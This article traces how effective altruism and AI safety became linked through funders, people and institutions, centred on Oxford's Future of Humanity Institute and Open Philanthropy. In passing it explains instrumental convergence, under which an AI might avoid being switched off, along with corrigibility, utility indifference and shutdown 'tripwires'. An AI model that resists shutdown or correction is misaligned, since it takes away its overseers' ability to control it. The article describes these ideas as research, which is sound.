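# Effective altruism and AI safety organisations: shared people, money and institutions

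## Effective altruism, AI safety and the ties between them

Effective altruism (EA) is the idea of using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with one's money and time, and the movement that grew around it. AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, and includes technical research, policy work and the evaluation of AI systems. Effective altruists first concentrated on global poverty. Since then, people from the movement have founded, funded, housed or staffed many AI safety organisations, and some have held posts in both EA and AI safety organisations.

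In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019), who co-founded the movement, gives the definition adopted by its main support organisation, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). It defines effective altruism as using evidence and reason to work out how to benefit others as much as possible, and then acting on the answer. As a working assumption, MacAskill takes doing good to mean promoting wellbeing, with everyone's wellbeing counting equally. The definition imposes no duty, so a person can take part without believing that anyone is obliged to. He reports that 80 per cent of effective altruism leaders in a 2015 survey wanted the definition to leave out any demand for sacrifice.

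### From Singer's pond to the Centre for Effective Altruism

The argument that inspired the movement was more demanding. The Australian philosopher Peter Singer wrote *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) while some nine million refugees from East Bengal lacked food and shelter. He argues that if we can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do so. He rests his case on a weaker version, that we must prevent something very bad if we can do so without giving up anything morally significant. For example, someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, even if their clothes will get muddy.

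Few people dispute that you should rescue the child in the pond. Singer's principle makes no exception for distance or for the number of other people who could help, so a child in Bengal has the same claim. He rejects the objection that nobody owes more than £5 because the relief fund would have enough if everyone gave that amount. This would follow only if everyone did give £5, and they don't. He concludes that giving is a duty rather than an act of generosity.

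In the 2000s, eight friends who worked in finance were trying to decide where to give. According to GiveWell's *Our Story* (2018), they asked private foundations for their research on charities, but the foundations refused. In 2007, two of the friends, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and began working full-time on GiveWell, which studies how much good charities do with their money.

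In 2009 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, inspired by Singer's ideas, decided to commit a large part of his income to effective charities. That November he and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, a society whose members promise to give at least a tenth of their income. It had 23 founding members, according to its anniversary post *Giving What We Can is celebrating our 15th birthday*, and within a year 64 people had joined and pledged $21 million between them.

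Giving What We Can's pledge, now called the 10% Pledge, was originally about poverty in developing countries. In 2014 the organisation widened the pledge's purpose to improving the lives of others. According to a November 2026 article in Infobae, an Argentine news site, this let signers give to animal welfare or to reducing catastrophic risks from technology. Before the change, a commenter in the forum debate *Should Giving What We Can change its pledge* doubted that a looser pledge would move much new money, because several of its supporters implied that they would keep giving as they already did. The commenter also feared a loss of focus, because poverty was the cause that drew newcomers in. Membership has grown a great deal since, but it might have grown faster under the old wording. Infobae counts nearly 11,500 signers in 120 countries, including Dario Amodei, who signed in 2010 and later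 co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

In February 2011 MacAskill and Ben Todd started 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. Both it and Giving What We Can wanted to hire staff, and for that they needed a registered charity above them. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) became that charity, and seventeen people voted on its name in December 2011. According to the EA Forum, the movement's own discussion site, the founders never intended CEA to have a public presence. But the phrase "effective altruism" spread from the charity to the movement.

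### How effective altruists choose causes

GiveWell compares charities. Effective altruists also compare whole problems, and ask which of them deserves the next person or the next dollar, a practice they call cause prioritisation. The usual method is the one in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. It has three factors. Scale is how much better the world would be if people solved the problem. Solvability, which others call tractability, is the share of the problem that a doubling of effort would solve. Neglectedness is how little money and labour the problem already gets. Their product is the good that one more dollar does:

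good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The intermediate terms cancel. The last factor, neglectedness, is high when a problem has a small budget, because one dollar is then a larger percentage of the total. Since problems differ so widely, 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times as much, and adds the scores.

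The argument that led effective altruists from poverty to AI begins with Singer's claim that distance in space makes no moral difference. Many effective altruists think the same of distance in time. If people born in a thousand years matter as much as people alive now, and if there may be vastly more of them, then the worst disasters are those from which humanity never recovers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "existential risks" for risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. As Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) point out in *Essays on Longtermism*, ordinary long-term planning covers decades or perhaps a century, whereas longtermists take seriously the effects of present acts thousands or even millions of years from now. Longtermists therefore look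 for threats that could soon cut that future off and that few people are working on, and advanced AI fitted that description in the early 2010s.

With scores from 80,000 Hours' own scales, the comparison might run as follows. The inputs for AI and for solvability are illustrations, not estimates.

| | Extreme poverty | Risk from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 14 (ending it altogether) | 14 (cutting the risk of extinction by 1%) |
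| Neglectedness | 0 ($100 billion a year or more) | 8 ($10 million a year) |
| Solvability | 6 (doubling effort solves 10%) | 4 (doubling effort solves 1%) |
| Total | 20 | 26 |

A six-point lead is a factor of a thousand. 80,000 Hours reached a similar ratio with its own inputs in 2016, when it rated risks from AI over a thousand times more promising than health in the developing world, according to *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, an entry on Effective Altruism Concepts, a reference site about the movement. In the example above, the two problems tie on scale and AI does worse on solvability, so AI's whole lead comes from how little money it gets. That lead shrinks as funding grows. At $1 billion a year, the neglectedness score for AI drops from 8 to 4, and its thousandfold advantage becomes tenfold.

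The moral judgement is in the first row, which values a 1% cut in the risk of extinction as much as the end of extreme poverty. If 1% means one percentage point, the cut would prevent about 80 million expected deaths among the roughly eight billion people now alive. A risk of that size would deserve attention even without longtermism. Longtermism matters most when the cut is a tiny fraction of a percent, because nearly all the value then lies in people not yet born.

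### Premises a critic can refuse

A critic can reject this reasoning at several steps, the first of which is Singer's principle. Some people hold that our only duty is to do no harm, so robbing the poor is wrong, while helping them is generous but not required. The online guide *Peter Singer Famine, Affluence, and Morality* includes this objection and responds with the drowning child example, in which a passer-by who walks on has harmed nobody but still seems to have done wrong.

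In *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, the political theorist Yascha Mounk told MacAskill that many donors give out of love for one town or one faith, and that telling them their money would go further elsewhere misses the point. MacAskill conceded that not all giving has to follow EA principles, and claimed only that people should be motivated in part by a wish to improve the world impartially. Others object to measuring the value of giving. In the Associated Press' *Peter Singer, a champion of effective altruism, brings his giving movement* (December 2026), the fundraiser and academic Amy Schiller gives the example of a children's theatre troupe in a rural community, which might transform a few lives but score poorly on any metric.

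The dispute over longtermism is as much about prediction as about value. Greaves and colleagues asked their contributors, who included supporters and critics, how far anyone can predict or control the far future, among other things. Someone can consistently believe that future people count fully and that we do not know which acts will help them. This objection about prediction has less force against work on AI risk than against a plan to improve the institutions of the year 3000, since a catastrophe in this century would harm people who are already alive. But it still applies when we ask whether a particular piece of AI safety work lowers the risk or raises it.

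The scores also rest on assumptions. 80,000 Hours treats a 10% chance of solving a whole problem as equal to definitely solving a tenth of it, but a donor who dislikes long shots may prefer malaria nets. The organisation acknowledges that neglect is a good sign only when others neglect a problem for bad reasons. It gives the example of ageing, a huge problem that gets little money partly because many scientists think it is very hard to solve. If researchers once neglected AI risk because they had examined it and judged it remote, low spending was weaker evidence of an opportunity than the score implies.

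None of these refusals requires anyone to reject AI safety. A person who cares only about the living can still fear advanced AI, and a convinced effective altruist can rank AI safety below other causes. Singer told the Associated Press that AI safety is one element of EA and, in his view, not the majority element. He was replying to the Trump administration, whose Defense Department had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on social media. He gave no figures, and his own work is on poverty and animals, so his answer is better evidence that the movement is varied than that AI safety is a minority of it.

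### AI safety's roots outside effective altruism

Concern about advanced AI is older than EA as an organised movement. Some of it came from transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome human biological limits and who had long discussed the Singularity, the arrival of an intelligence greater than ours. In January 2003, almost nine years before the vote in Oxford, a contributor to the wiki of the transhumanist mailing list SL4 wrote a page headed "EffectiveAltruism", arguing that work on the Singularity was the most effective altruism available.

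Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. He co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety. The rationalist community, an online and Bay Area circle whose members try to reason more carefully about evidence and probability, grew up around his writing and the forum LessWrong. An AFP explainer that The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, ran in October 2026 traces much of effective altruism's interest in AI to the rationalists and describes heavy overlap in the two movements' membership and ideas.

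doc.surf's *Effective altruism*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, dates the start of the convergence to the second half of the 2000s. On one side were the charity evaluators around GiveWell and the pledgers and career advisers of Oxford; on the other were the Singularity Institute, LessWrong and the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that Bostrom had founded in 2005. By 2019 they were close enough for Nate Soares of MIRI and Toby Ord of the Future of Humanity Institute to appear on MacAskill's list of those who had formally endorsed CEA's definition of EA.

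Neither effective altruism nor the AI safety community simply produced the other, and in academic machine learning their contributions are harder to separate. Researchers there had professional reasons to study systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions or optimise the wrong objective. MacAskill credits the EA community with "significant impetus and support" in 2016 for making technical AI safety a mainstream area of the field. Although he is an interested party, he claims only that effective altruists helped advance this research.

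### Money, people, premises and ideas

Four kinds of tie connect effective altruism and AI safety, and money is the easiest to trace. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds AI safety among other causes, began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy's *About Us* names Tuna and Moskovitz as its main funders. It separated from GiveWell in June 2017 and took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It also funds journalists who cover these ties. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026) discloses that Coefficient Giving is the publication's primary funder.

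The same article gives an example of a tie through people. Karnofsky, who co-founded both GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic. Shared offices also create ties by putting people in daily contact, as they did for CEA and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Ideas can spread without shared people or offices. Open Philanthropy devised the three-factor framework, 80,000 Hours developed it with staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, and readers who have never met any of them can use it to choose a career.

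An organisation may take a grant from EA donors without sharing any of their philosophy, and a researcher may have chosen their career because of an EA argument but stopped identifying with EA years ago. Each tie therefore needs separate evidence.

A person has a dual role if they hold posts or duties in both EA bodies and AI safety organisations, either at the same time or one after the other. For example, the student organiser who moderated *Community building in effective altruism (panel discussion)* had previously led Stanford's EA group and was leading Stanford AI Alignment by the time of the panel.

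Such people may be doing direct work or community building. Direct work is the research, evaluation or policy work itself, such as testing an AI model for dangerous abilities. Community building is recruiting, teaching and connecting people who share EA's aims, for instance by starting a student group. Giving What We Can's *Community building for effective altruism* compares the two. A donor can pay one researcher to work on global health for a year, or pay for a university fellowship after which three participants go into global health and development jobs. The fellowship looks like the better use of the money, but only if those three would otherwise have done something less useful. Counterfactual impact is effective altruists' term for the difference between what happened and what would have happened anyway.

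Field-building is recruiting and training people for AI safety work, whether or not they are involved in EA. A safety research course open to any machine-learning student would count. In practice, field-building overlaps with community building. EA Forum's *Field-building* gives as examples both a research scholars' programme at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Effective Altruism Global conferences.

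## The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, 2005–2024

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) opened in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy in 2005, four years before Giving What We Can and six years before CEA was named. Nick Bostrom directed it throughout. At first it worked mostly on human enhancement, with money from a technology entrepreneur and the European Union. By the time it closed in April 2024, AI was its dominant subject, Open Philanthropy was its most important funder, and it shared a building with CEA.

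Two people have written long histories of FHI. Anders Sandberg, who wrote *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), worked there from January 2006 until it closed, and he warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, by the journalist Tom Ough (Asterisk magazine, November 2024), relies mainly on interviews with former staff, including Bostrom. Chris Timpson, who became chair of the philosophy faculty in 2018, declined to comment, and the university answered Ough's detailed questions with the brief statement it had already released. Both histories therefore describe the quarrel with Oxford mostly from FHI's side.

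### From human enhancement to AI

Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow at Oxford when he heard from another philosopher, Julian Savulescu, that James Martin, who had made his money in IT, wanted to fund research there on the future. Bostrom took his case to the university's development office, and in 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history. A small part of the gift funded FHI for its first three years. Bostrom stresses that there was no single turning point, according to *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough 2025), a book chapter about the institute. FHI staff nonetheless tell a story in which he sat next to Martin at a donors' dinner and won him over.

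In those years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Its first major project, ENHANCE, ran on EU money from 2006 to 2008 and studied the ethics of improving human abilities, with FHI working mainly on cognition. Staff were already writing about existential risk on the side, and in 2008 they held a conference on global catastrophic risks where Eliezer Yudkowsky spoke. FHI also helped start the group blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006. LessWrong grew out of that blog, so FHI's ties to the rationalists are older than its ties to organised effective altruism.

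FHI turned to AI around 2010. Sandberg explains that the academic debate on enhancement had by then settled into fixed positions, while AI and existential risk looked more urgent. Bostrom had also begun a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). In January 2011, FHI held its first conference on AI, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind spoke. It hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012.

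Large grants from effective altruist funders came later. Sandberg lists these main sums:

| Funder | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School (James Martin's gift) | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| Oxford Martin School, technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private individuals | before 2016 | £0.76 million |
| Future of Life Institute, a non-profit working on risks from technology | 2015 | $1.8 million |
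| European Research Council | after 2014 | €2 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3 million |

Open Philanthropy's two grants came to about three and a half times what the Martin School, Amlin and private individuals had given combined. The money enlarged an institute that had chosen to work on AI years earlier. Some of the private donors may have been effective altruists, but Sandberg doesn't name them.

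FHI's early funding came with conditions. Amlin paid for research on whether insurers that rely on the same catastrophe models might all fail together. Sandberg found the work useful but not a natural fit, and more generally recalls doing less relevant research to bring in funding. He describes Open Philanthropy's money as unrestricted, and FHI could use it to hire for its own agenda.

According to Sandberg, effective altruists took existential risk and the study of humanity's long-run prospects from FHI, and FHI in turn began to choose research topics by their counterfactual impact. This fits FHI's promise on its website in 2016 to pursue questions that were critically important, unduly neglected and open to some known method of study. Those criteria are very close to the scale, neglectedness and solvability in 80,000 Hours' framework. But Bostrom had written in April 2006, before the movement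 existed, that FHI looked for questions it could analyse and where new insight would be most valuable. Sandberg also remembers early discussions about leaving worthy topics to others. Some of the resemblance may therefore come from people who already thought alike.

### Ord, Cotton-Barratt and Bowerman

Toby Ord's dual role, as an FHI researcher and co-founder of Giving What We Can, is the best documented. Ough describes him as one of the first people Bostrom chose, and the two published a paper together in 2006 on bias in judgements about human enhancement. In 2009 Ord was introduced to William MacAskill, then a graduate student, and over coffee in a graveyard they talked for five hours about the duty to give and how best to do it. They founded Giving What We Can that November as a society for people who gave to fight poverty. Ord remained at FHI throughout, so for years he also worked at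 an institute that studied the far future.

Some of Ord's work at FHI directly addressed global poverty. In a 2013 essay he showed that health programmes in poor countries differ in cost-effectiveness by several orders of magnitude, so a funder who fails to prioritise can easily lose 99% of the good the money could have done. FHI includes the essay among its key papers. His book *The Precipice* (2020) made the case to a general audience for taking existential risk seriously. Sandberg considers it the first book on the subject for general readers.

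Ord could speak about extinction to people who already trusted him on malaria, which probably helped the argument spread among effective altruists. It is harder to say how much the movement as a whole owes to FHI. In its closing statement, FHI counts effective altruism among the ideas it helped to germinate. Ough goes further in his chapter, writing that the EA community owed its existence to FHI staff. That is fair if "staff" means Ord, but his pledge grew out of Singer's argument about poverty, which had little to do with Bostrom's research. FHI has a stronger claim to credit for the movement's later interest in existential risk.

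The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt worked with both CEA and FHI through the Global Priorities Project, their collaboration on setting policy priorities and handling new technological risks. The project ran a workshop with Finland's foreign ministry that FHI took part in, and Cotton-Barratt co-wrote the resulting report on diplomacy and existential risk (2017). He and Ord also refined the definition of existential risk by tying it to the expected value of the future.

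At FHI, Cotton-Barratt led the Research Scholars Programme, which began in 2018. FHI's vacancies had drawn plenty of applicants, but staff often found them too narrow and too uninterested in connecting their research with anyone else's. The programme employed promising young researchers for two years so that they could learn the institute's way of working before they had to specialise. Ough writes that colleagues knew Cotton-Barratt for spotting people with potential and steering them towards productive questions. The programme was field-building, but the scholars also did direct work. Two of them worked with Owain Evans, a researcher in alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), on a test of whether AI models give truthful answers. AI developers still used the test when Ough wrote.

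Niel Bowerman was FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017. Neither Sandberg nor Ough's magazine history gives a job title at an EA organisation for him or for Cotton-Barratt, so the evidence in both cases is joint work. Bowerman co-wrote the 2014 FHI paper *Unprecedented Technological Risks* with six others, including Bostrom, Cotton-Barratt, Ord and, from the EA side, MacAskill. This is weaker evidence than Ord's two long-standing roles, but it places Bowerman in a group that was writing policy advice across the two organisations before he helped to run FHI.

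The overlap gave CEA access to researchers who had studied these risks for years, and it gave FHI a partner for policy work outside the university. But FHI's staff also had to meet the expectations of two cultures with different ideas about openness and speed, which caused trouble when Cotton-Barratt resigned in 2021.

### Littlegate House and Trajan House

FHI spent about its first fifteen years in Littlegate House, an office building in central Oxford. In the early years it shared offices there with the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, another Oxford research group, and Sandberg writes that FHI developed inside and alongside the centre. By October 2019 it was running out of room. At its peak it had about 40 staff, plus interns and visitors, and desks filled every available space.

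In 2021 FHI moved to Trajan House, a former school on Mill Street converted into offices for FHI, the Global Priorities Institute and various non-profits, including CEA. Sandberg says the lunch room was meant to get people from different organisations to talk to each other. University rules still applied to FHI's staff, and barred university employees from using the building's nap room.

Open Philanthropy helped to pay for a new office that CEA would share with FHI, the Global Priorities Institute and the Forethought Foundation, which researched how to use scarce resources to do the most good. It recommended two grants for the office, totalling $776,271, to the University of Oxford and CEA. The combined judgements of a panel called the Committee for Effective Altruism Support determined the amount.

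Open Philanthropy made a separate grant of £1.5 million to Effective Ventures Foundation, the charity formerly named the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which housed the project of that name and several others. Open Philanthropy said the grant was for office space for FHI, shared with other organisations doing research related to longtermism. It listed the grant under its programme for growing and empowering the community of people working to reduce global catastrophic risks.

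That purpose shows that Open Philanthropy treated FHI's rent as an investment in a community rather than a research cost, even though FHI was a university research group. It paid the rent money to an EA charity. This doesn't mean that CEA had any say over FHI's research, and neither Sandberg nor Ough suggests that it did.

### What FHI produced

*Superintelligence* reached the most people. It became a New York Times bestseller and was praised by Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman, who would later run OpenAI. It drew on two claims that FHI researchers had helped to formalise. The orthogonality thesis is that a system's intelligence puts no limit on its goals, so a very capable AI need not have decent ones. The instrumental convergence thesis is that many different final goals lead to the same intermediate steps, such as gathering resources or avoiding being switched off. Together, they imply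 that a system could become dangerous even if nobody designed it to be malicious.

In 2010 Armstrong proposed "utility indifference", which means designing an AI so that it gains nothing from influencing certain events, such as its own shutdown. In 2015 he, Yudkowsky and two others published a paper on corrigibility, the property of accepting correction from human operators. Evans and others studied how a person could step in during training to block a system's harmful mistakes. In 2019 Eric Drexler, an engineer at FHI, disputed the view of AI in *Superintelligence*. He argued that businesses would often have little need for a single AI agent with its own goals, because many separate AI services could do the same work.

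FHI also studied what governments and companies should do. Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled an AI race in which a winner-takes-all prize pushes competitors to take fewer safety precautions. Allan Dafoe joined in 2017 to set up the Governance of AI Program, which became FHI's largest team. An FHI workshop led to a widely read 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, co-written by Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Katja Grace led a survey in which AI experts expected human-level AI within a few decades and gave a non-trivial probability to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

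Dafoe's programme left the university in 2021 to escape restrictions from the faculty's administration, and became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), one of the best-known organisations in AI governance. GovAI was then, for a time, legally a project of the EA charity once called CEA. *Effective Ventures Foundation*, the trustees' report and accounts for the year to June 2025, records that GovAI became fully independent of the charity on 15 November 2024.

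Several former staff moved into AI companies. Jan Leike, who did alignment research at FHI, later helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He then led alignment work at OpenAI and was at Anthropic when Ough wrote in 2024. Ough says that a generation of FHI researchers went to leading AI companies, think-tanks and governments, but he gives no count. Leike's best-known work came after he left FHI, which makes it difficult to say how much of the credit belongs to the institute. Sandberg writes that many of FHI's outside associates did most of the work of building these fields, and that FHI gave them a stable place to meet.

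### How FHI closed

FHI's relations with the faculty had been poor for some time before it closed. Its administrators joked about a unit called "the Oxford", equal to 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant paid into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. The university, in turn, complained that FHI staff used Gmail when they should have used Outlook, and travelled without risk assessments. Staff also once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty had to pay the monthly bill.

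Several former staff told Ough that things got worse when Timpson became chair in 2018. FHI also received £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy and started the Research Scholars Programme that year, so its own growth could explain at least part of the change.

Former staff also blamed the university's slow procedures for preventing the expansion of a Covid-19 forecasting project. Jan Kulveit, a researcher at FHI, had led the project during the first wave and wanted to extend it to warn the world of a possible second. A philanthropic funder offered the money, but accepting it through the university proved too difficult, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers.

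The faculty took the decisive step in 2020, when it froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. FHI had plenty of money, including £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy, much of which it never managed to spend, but the freeze left it short of staff. Sandberg explains that FHI hired on contracts of two or three years because dismissing anyone at Oxford was practically impossible, and that it offered only about 30% of recruits an extension. It therefore had to keep hiring to replace people whose contracts ended. The faculty sometimes relaxed the freeze after negotiation, but by June 2022 FHI's headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level.

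As relations worsened, FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press the university's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. Staff told Ough that Oxford did not take this well. A large donor has influence in a university, but faculty members could easily have seen the request as outside pressure.

Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021. In a letter to Bostrom, which he shared with FHI staff and some of the institute's allies, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised his management. He wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, did not put effort into communicating with staff, and put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university, and that this had harmed the institute. Someone else passed the letter on to the faculty. Cotton-Barratt told Ough that he had hoped the letter would help FHI improve. Bostrom thought it was a well-meant blunder that came from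 an effective altruist culture of extreme openness, and said it set FHI back administratively by about a year.

Hopes rose briefly in the summer of 2022, when staff at Trajan House travelled to the Bahamas to discuss grants with the crypto billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. Ord was apparently one of the few who held back. Bankman-Fried's company, FTX, failed that autumn.

FHI's next setback was an email that Bostrom had sent to a transhumanist mailing list in 1996, when he was 23. Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist turned critic, found it in the list's archive. Bostrom had written that he believed Black people were less intelligent than white people, and had used a racial slur to illustrate how others would hear the claim. He had added that he did not dislike Black people. When he learned that the email was about to become public, he published it himself on 9 January 2023, with an apology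 in which he repudiated it and called it disgusting. He also wrote that he was not an expert on whether genes contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups. Some FHI staff disapproved of the apology, and Torres and other critics took the episode as evidence that eugenics lay behind longtermism.

The university suspended Bostrom while it investigated, and he could not contact his colleagues or work for FHI. Staff who asked about their future were told it was a matter for the director. In August 2023 a representative told him that the university did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere, and he went back to work.

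By then senior staff had considered several ways to save FHI. Bostrom could have stayed in charge of research and handed management to a chief executive. FHI could have joined one of Oxford's colleges, moved to the Faculty of Physics or left the university altogether, as GovAI had. None of these plans went ahead, partly because staff valued the Oxford name. They suspected the philosophy faculty of sabotaging the move to physics, but Ough reports no evidence of this.

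In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. One researcher, Lewis Hammond, learnt in March 2024 from a university IT worker, who had come about his computer, that FHI was closing. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

### Why it closed

Administrative friction is the best-supported explanation for the closure, because both sides describe it. The university told Bostrom that it lacked the capacity to manage FHI, and FHI blamed "administrative headwinds" within the faculty in its closing statement. Most press coverage added little to this. 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down*, for instance, quoted the statement to explain the closure.

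The admissions from FHI's own side are more telling, because they come from people who were sympathetic to it and had no obvious reason to invent faults. Sandberg writes that FHI did too little to maintain its relationship with the faculty, misjudged how its messages would sound there, and outgrew its informal structure without replacing it well. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator, wrote on the EA Forum that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Cotton-Barratt's letter made a similar complaint while there was still time to act on it. Nobody has publicly explained why the faculty chose a freeze in 2020 over a milder remedy.

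Academic culture is also a well-supported explanation, and it helps to show why the philosophy faculty and FHI found each other so exasperating. Bowerman told Ough that the faculty's "currency" was well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". FHI had grown larger than the faculty that housed it and employed far more non-philosophers than philosophers. Bostrom wanted to hire quickly for whatever question mattered next, and he saw the faculty as a place that replaced one teacher of ancient philosophy with another every forty years. That is his caricature, and the faculty has not given its version, but an academic from another department also had the impression that Oxford's philosophers did not think much of FHI.

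Damage to FHI's reputation cannot explain how the trouble began, because the freeze came more than two years before the email surfaced and about two years before FTX collapsed. That damage may have affected how FHI ended, as the decision on contracts followed within months of the investigation. Bostrom asked whether the email had played a part, and says the university told him it had not. Oxford has not contradicted him. The university could still have become less willing to defend the institute after clearing him of racism, but there is no evidence to settle whether it did.

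There is less evidence that Oxford objected to effective altruism itself. Ough quotes an unnamed former CEA employee who thought the university had "a weird beef" with the movement, driven by personal grudges. Ough suspects that the move to Trajan House did not help, but FHI moved after the freeze had begun. EA ties did make the quarrel worse through the appeal to the vice-chancellor and, if Bostrom is right about where the letter's openness came from, through the letter. Both the appeal and the letter arose from a dispute that already existed.

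The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) outlasted FHI, which suggests that the faculty they both belonged to did not simply want to be rid of longtermists. GPI shared Trajan House with FHI and CEA, and was to share the office that Open Philanthropy's $776,271 supported. Some of its research was also close to FHI's. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an FHI intern, published an economic analysis of growth and existential risk as a GPI working paper. GPI was still open when Ough wrote in November 2024, seven months after FHI had closed. He describes it as less zany than FHI and easier for other academics to recognise as scholarship.

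But GPI has since closed too. *Effective Ventures Foundation*, a report by Effective Ventures' trustees, says that both institutes have ceased operations but gives no date or reason for GPI's closure. It also describes FHI as an affiliate during a financial year that began after FHI had shut, so its wording is a poor guide to timing. GPI's survival in 2024 is still good evidence against a purge of effective altruists. It is much weaker evidence that a more conventional FHI would have lasted, since GPI was more conventional and outlived FHI by less than three years.

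## Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund as donors

Open Philanthropy gave the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) more money than it managed to spend. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, who has since left, had earlier argued publicly against funding the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). By 2025 Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving, was by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. The FTX Future Fund was a second very large donor to the field for nine months in 2022, until FTX failed.

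### The case against the Singularity Institute

Karnofsky first heard about AI risk in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, from admirers of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute (renamed MIRI in 2013). He found the subject fascinating but felt unqualified to judge it. In a GiveWell blog post (2010), he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off. He still didn't think the institute was a strong opportunity for a donor.

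He argued the point the next year with Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who had helped build Skype. In their published exchange, Tallinn and Karnofsky (2011) discuss what research could be useful so early. Tallinn wanted tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it behaved unexpectedly. Karnofsky thought some of the institute's work was like trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use.

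GiveWell's readers asked about the Singularity Institute so often that in 2012 Holden Karnofsky published a long critique of it on LessWrong, where the institute's supporters would see it. GiveWell stood behind the decision not to recommend the institute, but Karnofsky took sole responsibility for the arguments.

The institute reasoned that someone might build an AI far more intelligent than humans within 20 to 100 years. This AI would probably try to maximise some goal, and nobody would be able to stop it. Most of the goals it could have would leave no room for what people value. The institute therefore wanted a theory of "Friendly" AI, whose goals would be good for humans, before anyone built an AI with harmful goals.

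Karnofsky replied that a supposedly Friendly AI would itself be extraordinarily dangerous. He imagined that the institute had built one and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked a formal argument for its safety. He put the chance of a catastrophe above 90% if the institute then switched the AI on. He quoted Wei Dai, a LessWrong commenter, who had pointed out that cryptographers have spent decades proving systems secure and still find proofs that were wrong or relied on a bad definition of security. The institute would have to get a harder proof right without any experiments.

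Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer design, which he called "tool" AI. Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and shows it to the driver, who can ignore it, whereas an agent would work out the route and then drive the car. Both programs first calculate which action scores highest on some measure. If programmers can separate that calculation from acting on the result, they can have the program explain its answer and leave the acting to people. Karnofsky expected very powerful AI to work this way by default, because nearly all existing software did. Such a tool might even solve the problem of Friendliness.

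Some people had told him that companies or governments would build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. He answered that anyone that reckless would hardly slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness, so the remedy was to stop them from launching unsafe systems.

The institute's scenario also depended on a sudden jump to general intelligence. If specialised AI systems changed the world first, a theory written in 2012 would be useless by the time it mattered. Karnofsky thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant.

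He also had doubts about the organisation. Its supporters mentioned Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil as backers, but he could find no statement from either man agreeing with its specific views. Its staff seemed to believe they were unusually rational, but he saw no achievements to show it. In 2009 someone had stolen $118,803 from the institute, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

Supporters of the institute often told Karnofsky that its goal was so important that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation. He considered this a form of "Pascal's mugging", in which a large enough imagined payoff outweighs any doubt about whether it is real. He noted that Yudkowsky and other leaders at the institute also rejected the argument. The same problem can arise with any method that multiplies scale by the odds of success, including 80,000 Hours' framework.

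Karnofsky concluded that withholding money from the institute would probably do more for its mission than donating. But he called existential risk a fairly promising area for philanthropy, and suggested that donors who cared about it set money aside for better organisations in future.

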